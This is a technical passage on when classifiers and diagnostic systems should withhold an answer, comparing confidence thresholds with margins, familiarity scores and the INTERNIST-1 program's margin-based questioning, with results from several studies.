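Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with separating two reasons to reject a case. Ambiguity rejection applies to a case that lies between known answers, like patient A, whose findings fit two diseases almost equally well. Distance rejection, also called novelty rejection, applies to a case that resembles none of the examples the system learned from. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity rejection, because it assumes the designer knows all the possible answers.

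Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases also have different causes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes ambiguity to findings that don't determine the answer, or to a model too simple to capture the relationship between them. More training data may not help in either case. Unfamiliar cases can come from broken sensors, situations missing from the training data, or changes in the world since training.

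A test that separates the two leading diseases could help patient A. For the patient with the dissection, it would only shift probability between two wrong answers, so the system should defer or widen the list.

A margin can't detect unfamiliarity, even when it uses distances instead of probabilities. Dalitz describes one such measure, which Dasarathy proposed in 1995. Let d₁ be the distance from a case to the nearest training example, and d₂ the distance to the nearest example with a different answer. The confidence is

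1 − d₁/d₂

The relative margin is 0.9 for distances of 1 and 10 and also for distances of 100 and 1,000, although the second case is a hundred times as far from anything the system has seen.

### Adding a familiarity score

The simplest familiarity score is the average distance from a case to its k nearest training examples. To set the cut-off, a designer computes this average for each training example, using the other examples as neighbours, and picks the distance that only a small share of them, say 5%, exceed. The system then rejects new cases whose average distance is above the cut-off.

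Dalitz tested this method on 11,549 printed marks from two nineteenth-century books of Byzantine chant. The method was good at detecting broken or touching symbols but worse at detecting specks of dirt, because many of them looked like real dots and commas. A disease that isn't on the list can likewise produce a familiar set of findings. Chest pain and breathlessness are common in the records of patients with embolism, so a record of dissection may not look unusual.

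A familiarity score is also a poor replacement for confidence. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined a score called energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In their test on photographs, it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones better than the top probability did. But the gain came from scoring misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones, so a system that should reject both errors and unfamiliar images would do worse with energy than with the top probability.

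Their own method, SIRC, lets familiarity matter only when it is low. With the top probability as the measure of confidence, the system acts when

(1 − p₁) × (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

is below a cut-off. Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the case's familiarity is above the average for known kinds of case. Suppose the designer sets the cut-off so that a case of average familiarity needs a top probability of 0.90. A case three standard deviations below average then needs about 0.95, and one six below needs 0.995. For very familiar cases, the rule is almost the same as an ordinary threshold. Across many image collections and networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat the top probability alone.

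In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate, and the system acts only if each score passes its own cut-off. They tested a 100-category classifier on its usual test images mixed with images from outside those categories, and counted every outside image the system accepted as an error. When the outside images were very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits and textures, the best familiarity score lowered the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 36.8% to 31.3%. When they were similar to the training data, the best reduction was from 20.2% to 19.6%.

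Those figures use the best pair of cut-offs for the test images, so adding a second score could not make the result worse. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the cut-offs on one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of familiar images that the system accepted and classified correctly. F1 was 26.0 with both scores, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for familiarity alone. It would have been 31.9 with cut-offs chosen on the test images, so most of the possible gain depended on knowing what the unfamiliar inputs would look like.

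Rejecting a model's most uncertain predictions can lower its accuracy. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a cough detector's softmax confidence stayed high on unfamiliar sounds. The researchers then estimated uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Rejecting the most uncertain half of one set of recordings lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%.

### Language models without a right option

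*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 80.8% of the questions and GPT-4o on 61.8%.

A threshold on stated confidence would reverse that order. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A threshold of 0.8 would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's average confidence also fell more when the right option was missing, from 0.81 to 0.69, compared with a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

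*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six other models on questions about videos and found that their confidence hardly changed when the right option was removed. The models gave "None of the above" very little probability and the wrong option they chose a great deal, so a margin between the two would have been as misleading as an absolute threshold.

An explicit instruction to abstain can reduce wrong choices. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions, announced a penalty for wrong choices and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models in the main comparison still chose a wrong option on 9.9% to 52.2% of the questions. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had answered correctly in every earlier run, it chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when told only about the penalty, and 9.1% of the time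 when also told to abstain. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The instruction may be less effective outside mathematics, since GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 46.5% of 340 questions from mixed subjects.

Models that recognise missing answers more often may also decline questions they could have answered. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options for several questions about the same passage into one list, deleted some right answers and let the models reply "none". Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and declined 14% of the answerable ones. When each question had its own options and a printed "none of these", it answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and declined 27% of the answerable ones. Ten of the eleven text models declined more answerable questions in the second format. The lists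 also differed in length, so the printed option may not explain the whole change.

Eltahir and colleagues found that nine vision models answered between 96% and 100% of medical image questions that had no right answer. They ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better with more.

### One disease under two names

Suppose a system gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.36, "myocardial infarction" 0.34, embolism 0.20 and everything else 0.10. The first two are names for the same disease, so its combined probability is 0.70 and its lead over embolism is 0.50. But if the system counts them as separate answers, its top probability is 0.36 and its margin is 0.02, and it would defer under almost any cut-off.

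Duplicates can also put the wrong answer first. If embolism has probability 0.40 and six wordings of "heart attack" have 0.10 each, embolism leads by 0.30 and passes a margin of 0.25. Merging the six wordings gives heart attack 0.60. A threshold above one half prevents this mistake, because any answer that passes it has more probability than all the others combined.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in language models, which divide probability among all possible strings of text. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada". If "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 ranks "Canada" first, because the rarer wording has much less probability than "USA".

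When a question has fixed options, counting other wordings of those options can't change which one wins if the wordings' total probability is smaller than the top option's lead. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives an example in which the top option has 0.55, the second has 0.35 and unlisted wordings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belongs to the second option, it reaches only 0.45. Counting the unlisted wordings can still change whether the system acts, because the true margin could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30.

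Listing the options in the prompt shifts probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two worked examples, other wordings of the answer could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. For some other models, listing the options lowered accuracy.

Free-text answers need a different method. The system draws several answers, groups those with the same meaning and uses the largest group's share as its confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers by having a language model reduce each one to a short form. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) has a model sort ten answers into groups and instructs it to ignore phrases such as "I think" and differences in wording. If four answers are "heart attack", three are "myocardial infarction" and three are "pulmonary embolism", grouping the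 first two increases the lead from one vote to four.

A system should not group answers when the difference between them affects the decision. For example, two types of heart attack may need treatment with different urgency, and a system that merges them will look more certain about what to do than it should.

### Falling back to a broader category

Sometimes the leading answers are types of the same disease. Suppose bacterial pneumonia has a probability of 0.40, viral pneumonia 0.38 and embolism 0.22. The system can't name the type of pneumonia with much confidence, but it can report pneumonia with a probability of 0.78. It can find the right category by starting with the most specific diagnosis and moving to broader ones until one reaches the threshold.

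Broadening the category always works eventually, because a category's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities and can't fall as the category grows. The broadest category has a probability of one but is useless to a clinician. Knowing that a patient has pneumonia may be enough to decide whether to admit them to hospital, but the choice of antibiotics depends on the type of pneumonia.

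Grouping doesn't always widen the margin like this, because it also combines the rival answers. Suppose bacterial pneumonia has a probability of 0.45, viral pneumonia 0.10, and embolism, heart attack and heart failure 0.15 each. Bacterial pneumonia leads by 0.30. After grouping, lung infections have 0.55 and diseases of the heart and blood vessels have 0.45, so the lead falls to 0.10. A system that requires a margin of 0.25 would name the specific disease but not the broader category that contains it.

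### Two diseases at once

An older patient may well have both pneumonia and heart failure. A system that scores each disease as a separate yes-or-no question can give pneumonia 0.90 and heart failure 0.88, because the scores don't have to sum to one. Under a margin rule, the system defers because the scores differ by only 0.02, even though both diseases are very likely.

Softmax would only hide the problem. With no other diseases on the list, it would turn the same two logits into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.85 would then reject both diseases, although it accepts both when they are scored separately. Votes have the same weakness, since five answers of "pneumonia" and five of "heart failure" could mean that the model can't decide or that it has found both.

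When each diagnosis has a separate score, pneumonia should be compared with the absence of pneumonia. Its margin is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the margin for heart failure is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Each question has only two answers, so requiring a minimum score is again equivalent to requiring a minimum margin.

If a treatment is safe only when both diseases are present, the system needs their joint probability. With separate scores of 0.90 and 0.88, this lies between 0.78 (0.90 + 0.88 − 1) and 0.88, and the scores alone can't narrow the range. Margins are still useful for comparing diseases that exclude each other, but the system must be able to identify which ones do. INTERNIST-1 inferred this from the findings that each disease could explain.

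Separate scores can also help when the true disease is missing, because they can all be low. Scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 would fall below any reasonable threshold for acting, while softmax would turn the same logits into a top probability of 0.93. Separate scores can also be too high in unfamiliar cases, however, so this protection depends on how the system behaves with them.

### Requiring both a level and a lead

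A designer can combine the two rules and let the system act only if

p₁ ≥ t and p₁ − p₂ ≥ m

With the threshold t at 0.50 and the margin m at 0.25, the system defers on both patients. It defers on patient A because the top answer's lead over the second is too small, and on patient B because the top answer's own score is too low.

For many pairs of cut-offs, one of the conditions is redundant. When the probabilities sum to one, the limits given earlier mean that the lead condition matters only if m is above 2t − 1, and the level condition only if m is below (Kt − 1)/(K − 1). With five answers and a threshold of 0.90, both conditions matter only if m is between 0.80 and 0.875. The combined rule is therefore mainly useful at moderate thresholds.

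The table applies the rule to the examples above.

| Case | Top two scores | Level of 0.50 | Lead of 0.25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True disease missing | 0.94, 0.05 | pass | pass | acts on a wrong answer |
| Top disease has two names | 0.36, 0.34 | fail | fail | defers unnecessarily |
| Rival disease has six names | 0.40, 0.10 | fail | pass | avoids a wrong answer |
| Two diseases present | 0.90, 0.88 | pass | fail | defers unnecessarily |

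The combined rule prevents a wrong action only in the third row, where a threshold alone would have done the same. It does not protect against a missing disease. When two diseases coexist, requiring a lead as well as a threshold works worse than using the threshold alone.

It also lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. If 600 of 1,000 patients pass the level and 550 pass the lead, between 150 and 550 pass both. If 450 pass both, the hospital could reach the same coverage by dropping the lead requirement and raising the level. When the probabilities are accurate and all errors are equally harmful, this would give no more errors than the combined rule, by the exchange argument behind Chow's rule. The lead requirement is worth adding when confusing the top two answers does more harm than other mistakes.

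Merging duplicates first and comparing only diseases that exclude each other would remove the unnecessary deferrals in the table. The missing disease needs a separate check, such as a familiarity score, but adding one can also cause more deferrals. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this effect on familiar photographs in ten categories. The aim was to accept as many images as possible while keeping a statistical upper bound on the error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images to set the cut-off, a score based on how evenly the probabilities were spread accepted 84.8% of the test images. Combining that score with the top probability and a distance score reduced this to 80.6%, with a slightly higher error rate. With only 250 labelled images, the combined score couldn't meet the limit at any cut-off. The experiment used one trained network and no unfamiliar images, so it didn't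 test whether the distance score helps to detect them.

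## Measured comparisons on fixed inputs

To compare the two rules fairly, an experimenter runs one classifier on cases with known answers, ranks the cases once by top probability and once by margin, and counts the errors among the top cases in each ranking. The classifier's answers are the same in both rankings, so any difference in errors comes from the order in which each rule accepts the cases.

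### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system diagnoses ten patients and gets three wrong. Ranking the patients by top probability puts the wrong diagnoses third, seventh and tenth, while ranking by margin puts them sixth, eighth and tenth. The table shows the selective error as the system accepts more patients.

| Patients accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
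| Top probability | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots these error rates against coverage. The area under it is the average of the ten rates, which is 20.1% for top probability and 10.8% for the margin. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last and have an area of 6.5%. A random ranking would have an area of 30% on average, the same as the error rate over all ten patients.

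A less accurate classifier tends to have a larger area even if it ranks its cases well, so Heng and Soh also report a normalised area, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. In the example it is 0.58 for top probability and 0.18 for the margin. In practice the normalised area doesn't reach 0. If a patient's findings fit two diseases equally well, no score based on those findings can show whether the system picked the right one. Rabanser splits the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into five sources of error, one of which is poor ranking.

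The area can obscure the error rate at the number of patients a particular hospital accepts. If the hospital accepts six of the ten patients, both rules have an error rate of 17%, although one area is almost twice the other. The area also depends heavily on the first few cases. An error on the first case adds 29 percentage points, while an error on the last adds one. Kuboyama uses a version that divides the errors by all ten patients instead of by the number accepted, which reduces these contributions to 9.5 and 0.5 points.

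### When each ranking is the best possible

Heng and Soh treat the decision to act as a statistical test of whether the top answer is right. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about such tests, shows that the best score is a likelihood ratio. This is how common a case like this one is among the classifier's right answers, divided by how common it is among the wrong ones.

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer for 800 of 1,000 patients. Among the 100 patients with a certain set of findings, it is right for 90 and wrong for 10. Those findings occur in 90/800 = 11.25% of the right cases and 10/200 = 5% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25. The overall odds of a right answer are four to one, and multiplying them by 2.25 gives odds of nine to one for these patients. The overall odds are the same for everyone, so ranking patients by likelihood ratio is the same as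 ranking them by the chance that the top answer is right.

Ranking by top probability is optimal if that probability equals the chance that the top answer is correct. The proof requires the two to be equal in every case, while the usual calibration tests only check that they are equal on average.

As shown earlier, the log-odds margin exceeds the log-odds that the top answer is right by a term that depends on the answers ranked third or lower. If the runner-up has almost all the remaining probability, this term is close to zero and the margin is also nearly optimal. For example, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, the top answer leads the runner-up by 4.2 to one, and its odds of being right are 4 to one.

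If ten rivals have 0.02 each instead, the top answer still has 0.8, so its lead over the nearest rival is 40 to 1 while the odds are still 4 to 1. The margin would rank this case above one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, where the lead is only 19 to 1 but the top answer is more likely to be right. If the extra term is the same for every case, it doesn't change the ranking.

Heng and Soh support their assumption about the runner-up by citing image classifiers with high top-five accuracy. This is weak support, because top-five accuracy also counts cases where the right answer is in third, fourth or fifth place.

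Under these conditions, the margin can perform as well as the top probability but no better. If the margin performs better in an experiment, the classifier's top probability must have been an inaccurate guide to whether its answer was right.

### The experiments behind the recent margin scores

Recent work on logit margins largely follows Liang and colleagues. They tested trained classifiers for photographs, wildlife pictures and product reviews, both on familiar inputs alone and on familiar inputs mixed with changed ones. The changed inputs included digitally corrupted images, pictures from new camera locations, reviews by new reviewers and, in some tests, photographs from categories outside the classifier's list.

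EVA, a classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, had the largest gains. The table gives its average selective error over all coverages and over the lowest 10% of coverage, where the system accepts only its most confident cases.

| Test images | Top probability, up to 10% coverage | Logit margin, up to 10% coverage | Top probability, all coverages | Logit margin, all coverages |
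|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20% | 0.16% | 3.38% | 2.39% |
| Original and corrupted | 4.52% | 0.24% | 5.93% | 4.77% |
| Original and outside categories | 13.1% | 1.04% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| All three | 5.21% | 0.34% | 6.56% | 5.43% |

When the original images were ranked by top probability, the average error was almost as high at the lowest coverages as over the whole curve. Many of EVA's errors were therefore among the predictions with the highest probabilities. The margin ranked those cases much better, which would matter to a hospital that wanted a system to act only when it was nearly certain.

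The advantage disappeared on other tasks. On wildlife pictures with 178 possible answers, the average error over all coverages was 10.2% for the margin and 10.0% for the top probability. Adding pictures from new locations changed these to 10.0% and 10.1%. On product reviews with five possible answers, the averages were 12.5% for the margin and 12.3% for the top probability. Including new reviewers raised these to 14.2% and 14.0%.

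Liang and colleagues also trained a network that learns its own score for when to abstain, and compared that score with the margin and the top probability on the same network's answers. On ImageNet, the margin and the top probability performed about equally and beat the learned score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the margin and the learned score performed about equally and beat the top probability.

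Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. The methods included top probability, networks that learn to abstain, and groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. Earlier comparisons, they note, had covered at most ten datasets and seven methods. Most of the differences they found were not statistically significant, and the best method depended on the measure of performance, which is a reason not to expect one method to be best everywhere. The benchmark compares these approaches but doesn't settle whether a margin is better than a threshold.

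### Logits or differences?

A logit margin differs from a top probability in two ways. It uses raw logits instead of probabilities, and it takes a difference between two answers instead of one answer's level. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) lists all four combinations as separate confidence scores:

| | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Level | top probability | top logit |
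| Difference | probability margin | logit margin |

Comparing the top logit with the top probability helps separate the two effects. If logits were better in themselves, ranking by the top logit should work better. Heng and Soh tested both scores and the logit margin on several classifiers. CLIP matches images to written descriptions, EVA and ResNet50 are ordinary image classifiers, and DistilBERT is a small language model they trained to rate reviews. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

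| Classifier and test cases | Top probability | Top logit | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 9.08% | 9.08% | 4.83% |
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.32% | 4.53% | 2.33% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 9.67% | 12.7% | 8.61% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet and sketches | 23.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| DistilBERT, reviews | 12.2% | 12.6% | 12.4% |

The top logit never beat the top probability here, and it was clearly worse for EVA and ResNet50. The gap was much larger on the wildlife pictures, where Liang and colleagues found an average error of 24.7% for the top logit and 10.0% for the top probability. The margin's gains therefore depend on subtracting one logit from another, not just on using raw logits. The subtraction removes whatever raises or lowers all the logits for a case together.

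Softmax also removes such shared changes, so the top probability differs from the logit margin in that it depends on every alternative, not only the closest one.

Neither group tested the probability margin, so their results can't show whether subtracting probabilities would have worked as well as subtracting logits. Kuboyama compared the probability margin with the top probability and with entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, using the same image predictions for all three. Each score performed best in some of the tests.

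Combining the two rules adds little. For CLIP on ImageNet, a weighted sum of the top probability and the logit margin had an area of 4.82%, compared with 4.83% for the margin alone. Heng and Soh got a larger improvement by adding to the margin a measure of how much closer a new image was to training images the classifier had got right than to those it had got wrong. This lowered CLIP's area to 3.98%. With only about one labelled image per category, the area was 4.81%, almost the same as for the margin alone.

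### Why margins gain where they do

Changes in the data can't fully explain the margin's advantage. There was already a clear advantage with EVA on the original ImageNet photographs, and with ResNet50, adding sketches turned the margin's advantage into a small disadvantage.

The two rules are identical when there are only two possible answers. With more answers, the pattern is irregular. The margin did better than the absolute threshold on CIFAR-10, which has ten answers, but no better on wildlife pictures with 178. On ImageNet, it did better with some classifiers but not with the network that Liang and colleagues trained. Since the ImageNet categories were the same, the gain must depend partly on the classifier. The two rules can differ more when there are more possible answers, but the number of answers doesn't determine which rule is right.

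The scale of the logits is a more promising explanation. If the scale is wrong, the top probability gives the wrong weight to distant rivals, but the logit margins stay in the same order. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four overlapping groups of points on a plane. Their classifier gives each point a logit for each group, and they multiply all the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 before calculating probabilities. The multiplication doesn't change any answer, but as the multiplier grows, the risk-coverage curve for the top probability moves towards the margin's curve.

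They conclude that there is no natural scale to choose between the extremes. In this example, however, the correct scale follows from how the points were generated. Each group has a variance of 0.15 in every direction, so the true probability that a point x belongs to group j is proportional to

exp(wⱼ · x / 0.15)

Here wⱼ is the centre of group j, and wⱼ · x is the classifier's logit. The correct multiplier is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, which is larger than any of the four tested. With that multiplier, the top probability would equal the true chance of a right answer, and no other score could rank the points better.

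CLIP may be a more extreme case. Its logits measure the similarity between an image and a description. If these range from −1 to 1 and softmax is applied without rescaling, the top probability among 1,000 categories can't exceed about 0.7%, even for a perfect match. The probabilities would be almost equal, and ranking by the top probability would be much like ranking by the top logit. This would fit the identical areas of 9.08% in the table.

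Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for a wrong scale, but Heng and Soh didn't study calibration and used the unadjusted probabilities. Their results show that a margin can be much better than an untuned top probability, but not how much of that advantage would remain after tuning.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly on a disease-ranking program whose scores they could recalculate. They subtracted the part of each patient's scores that was common to all diseases, then adjusted the temperature. After both corrections, the top score was as good as the margin at selecting cases. For that program, at least, the margin's advantage came from avoiding two faults in the scores that a designer could also fix.

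### Ranking rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues give the most relevant comparison for diagnosis. They drew 2,000 patients from a collection of 10,374 published records, each with a list of findings and a confirmed genetic disease. The systems they tested included Exomiser, which clinicians use to rank candidate genes. They ran it on the patients' findings, without genetic data.

Exomiser's first choice was right for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people in a million. Among the 10% of these cases with the largest margins, it was right 29.0% of the time. The top score was not a reliable way to select cases.

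An error rate of 71% is still far too high for a system to act alone, although the ranking could help a clinic decide which suggestions to review first. Exomiser's top score is in points, not a probability, so the comparison is closer to top logit against logit margin than to top probability against margin. The same advantage appeared when Jiang and colleagues tested programs that find scientific abstracts relevant to a claim or match medical terms to a standard vocabulary. The advantage reversed when the task was to detect that the list contained no right answer, where the shared part of the score is useful.

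No ranking of a system's answers can select right answers that the system didn't produce. If a fraction p of its answers are right and it accepts a fraction c of the cases, its accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed p/c. Eight small language models named the right ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. At that rate, at most 46 of 1,000 patients would have a correct first choice, so if a model accepted the 100 top-ranked cases, at least 54 would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was right in 18.6% of cases, or 22.4% with step-by-step reasoning, so this limit would not rule out any accuracy if it accepted 10% of cases.

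### Why labelled cases are necessary

Jiang and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to choose between the rules from a system's scores without finding out which answers were right. Imagine two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients and the same scores, where a patient's top score is unrelated to the margin. In hospital A, the top answer is right only for the 500 patients with the largest margins, and in hospital B, only for the 500 with the highest top scores.

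Each hospital's system is right half the time overall. If both systems accept the 500 patients with the largest margins, hospital A's makes no errors and hospital B's is wrong about half the time. If they select by top score instead, the results are reversed. The designer cannot determine from the scores which hospital is which.

Comparing confidence scores can also require many labelled cases. When two classifiers give the same answer to a case, its label can't affect which one is more accurate, but it can affect which confidence score ranks cases better, because one score may accept the case early and the other late. In ten tests with image classifiers, Kuboyama had to read between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels to identify the best score with certainty. Allowing a score up to 0.0005 worse in area than the best lowered this to between 50% and 67%.

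### Language models and medical images

There is little direct evidence from language models. In Mariya's tests on medical exam questions with four options, the top probability ranked the answers slightly better than the log-odds margin did. The top probability also did slightly better with the review-rating model. These tasks have only four or five possible answers, so the results are weak evidence about a diagnosis with 50 candidates.

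Two other recent studies of multiple-choice questions use different main scores. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) uses the probability margin to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of the top option's probability, which ranks questions exactly as the top probability does, with a target error rate of at most 10%. The two studies have different goals, so their results can't be compared to decide between the rules.

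The margin between the top two diagnoses can be hard to define when they are written in free text. Jiang and colleagues point out that when a model generates several answers, the two with the highest scores are usually the same text, which leaves no runner-up. A margin is meaningful only after the system has grouped the answers or scored a fixed list of diseases.

None of these experiments compares the rules on medical images. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet and the wildlife pictures, and those results conflict. A hospital choosing a rule for its scan-reading system would have to rank its own past cases by each rule and compare the errors at the coverage it plans to use.

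## Diagnostic systems that ask, test and stop

In the experiments so far, each rule was applied once per case, to either accept or withhold the top answer. When a system can question a patient or order tests, the rule also affects which answer the system gives, because the leading disease may change before the system stops.

INTERNIST-1, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the 1970s, used only a relative margin. It settled on a diagnosis when the leading disease scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor, whatever the leader's own score. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program and reports its first systematic evaluation.

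### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

The program held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that can occur in a disease, such as symptoms, past illnesses and test results, and gave two ratings for each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding pointed to the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how many patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which rated how much it needed explaining in any patient. The team set these numbers by judgement because the medical literature lacked measurements for most of them.

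A disease's score is a sum of points for each finding:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | +1 | +4 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| Expected finding absent (frequency) | – | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Finding present but unexplained (import) | – | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

For a patient who may have alcoholic hepatitis, a fever adds only 1 point because so many diseases cause it. Jaundice adds 4 points, a history of alcoholism 10, and Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells, visible in a biopsy) 20. A normal appetite subtracts 15 points, since most patients with the disease lose theirs, and one unexplained finding of medium importance subtracts another 10. The total is 10 points.

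That total doesn't correspond to any probability, and it depends on how many findings the doctor enters, so a fixed score would be a poor signal for when to stop.

### Which diseases compete

INTERNIST-1 measured the leading disease's margin only against diseases that the patient might have instead. It identified these by comparing the findings that each disease failed to explain. If one disease's unexplained findings included all of the other's, the program treated the two as competitors. Otherwise, it allowed that the patient might have both.

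Suppose a patient has a fever, jaundice and a swollen knee. Disease A explains the fever and the jaundice, disease B explains only the fever, and disease C explains the fever and the knee. B competes with A because it explains nothing that A doesn't. A and C each explain a finding that the other doesn't, so the patient may have both, and the program ignores C when it measures A's lead.

After diagnosing A, the program sets aside the fever and the jaundice and starts again with the knee. In the next round, it gives bonus points to diseases that its knowledge base links to A.

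A margin works well with this procedure. The knee finding lowers the scores of A and B by the same number of points, because the penalty depends on the finding and not on the disease, so A's lead over B doesn't change. With a threshold on the score itself, the second illness would make the first look less certain by lowering A's score.

### Why the lead had to be 90 points

Miller and colleagues chose a lead of 90 points because it slightly exceeds the 80 points for a pathognomonic finding, one that occurs in only one disease. Even so, the scoring table implies that a single finding could sometimes settle a diagnosis, because a competing disease that can't explain the finding loses points. If two diseases have equal scores and a pathognomonic finding of import 5 appears, the disease it indicates gains 80 points and the other loses 40, for a lead of 120. With an import of 3, the lead is 90,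 which is just enough.

Weaker evidence has to accumulate before the system can reach a conclusion. A finding with an evoking strength of 3 for the leading diagnosis and 1 for its competitor adds 16 points to the lead, so if the two are tied, the system needs six such findings to conclude.

The program adds these points as if each finding were separate evidence, which Miller and colleagues identify as a fault. A patient with a high level of conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually has bilirubin in the urine too, but the program counts both in full. Suppose three results come from the same abnormality, and each has an evoking strength of 4 for the leading diagnosis and 1 for its competitor. Each result adds 36 points to the lead, so together they add 108 and take it past the cut-off, although the three may be worth little more than one. The same problem arises in Wald's test when errors in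 one reading make errors in the next more likely.

The program also concluded the leading diagnosis immediately if no other diagnosis competed with it. No minimum score applied here either, so the program could conclude a disease that explained the patient's findings poorly.

### How the lead determined the next question

When the lead was too small, INTERNIST-1 chose its questions according to how close the competitors were.

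| Competitors | Mode | Questions the program prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest is 46 to 89 points behind | Pursuing | Findings highly specific to the leader |
| Two to four diseases are within 45 points | Discriminating | Findings that spread the scores apart |
| Five or more diseases are within 45 points | Ruling out | Findings that most patients with these diseases have, so that a "no" removes some of them |

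The program therefore used the margin to decide both when to stop and what to ask next. It began with questions about the patient's history, then moved to physical examination and finally to laboratory tests. If it ran out of useful questions, it deferred by listing the remaining diseases in order of score, with a note that it couldn't choose between them.

*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) shows all three modes in one session. The patient was a man with a history of alcoholism, recent contact with rabbits or other small mammals, fever, jaundice and signs of kidney trouble. The program started in ruling-out mode with five liver diseases. Four "no" answers about abdominal pain lowered their scores, and systemic leptospirosis, a bacterial infection people can catch from animals, then ranked first. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, was the only competitor still on the displayed list.

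The program switched to discriminating mode, and a "yes" to shaking chills removed sarcoidosis from the list. It still didn't conclude, because it continued to consider a competitor it had hidden. In pursuing mode, it asked for more specific evidence until the leading diagnosis was ahead by twice the margin at which it hid competitors. A positive blood test for leptospirosis allowed it to conclude.

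The program then concluded that leptospirosis had also affected the liver, but it couldn't reach a conclusion about the kidneys. It had six candidates for the kidney disease, and after twenty or more further questions the list was essentially the same. The session ended when someone interrupted it.

### The 19-case test

Miller and colleagues evaluated the program on published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. They took the first 42 cases from 1969, a year whose cases they hadn't used during development. Before entering any of them, they read the final diagnoses and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that the program didn't know. That left 19 cases with 43 major diagnoses between them.

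The table compares the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who discussed each case for publication. A diagnosis is definite if whoever made it stated it outright, and tentative if it came first on a list they left unresolved. For the program, leaving the list unresolved counts as a deferral.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite diagnoses | 22 | 31 | 40 |
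| Right | 17 (77%) | 23 (74%) | 29 (73%) |
| Tentative diagnoses | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Right | 8 (57%) | 5 (50%) | 6 (75%) |
| Major diagnoses found, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |

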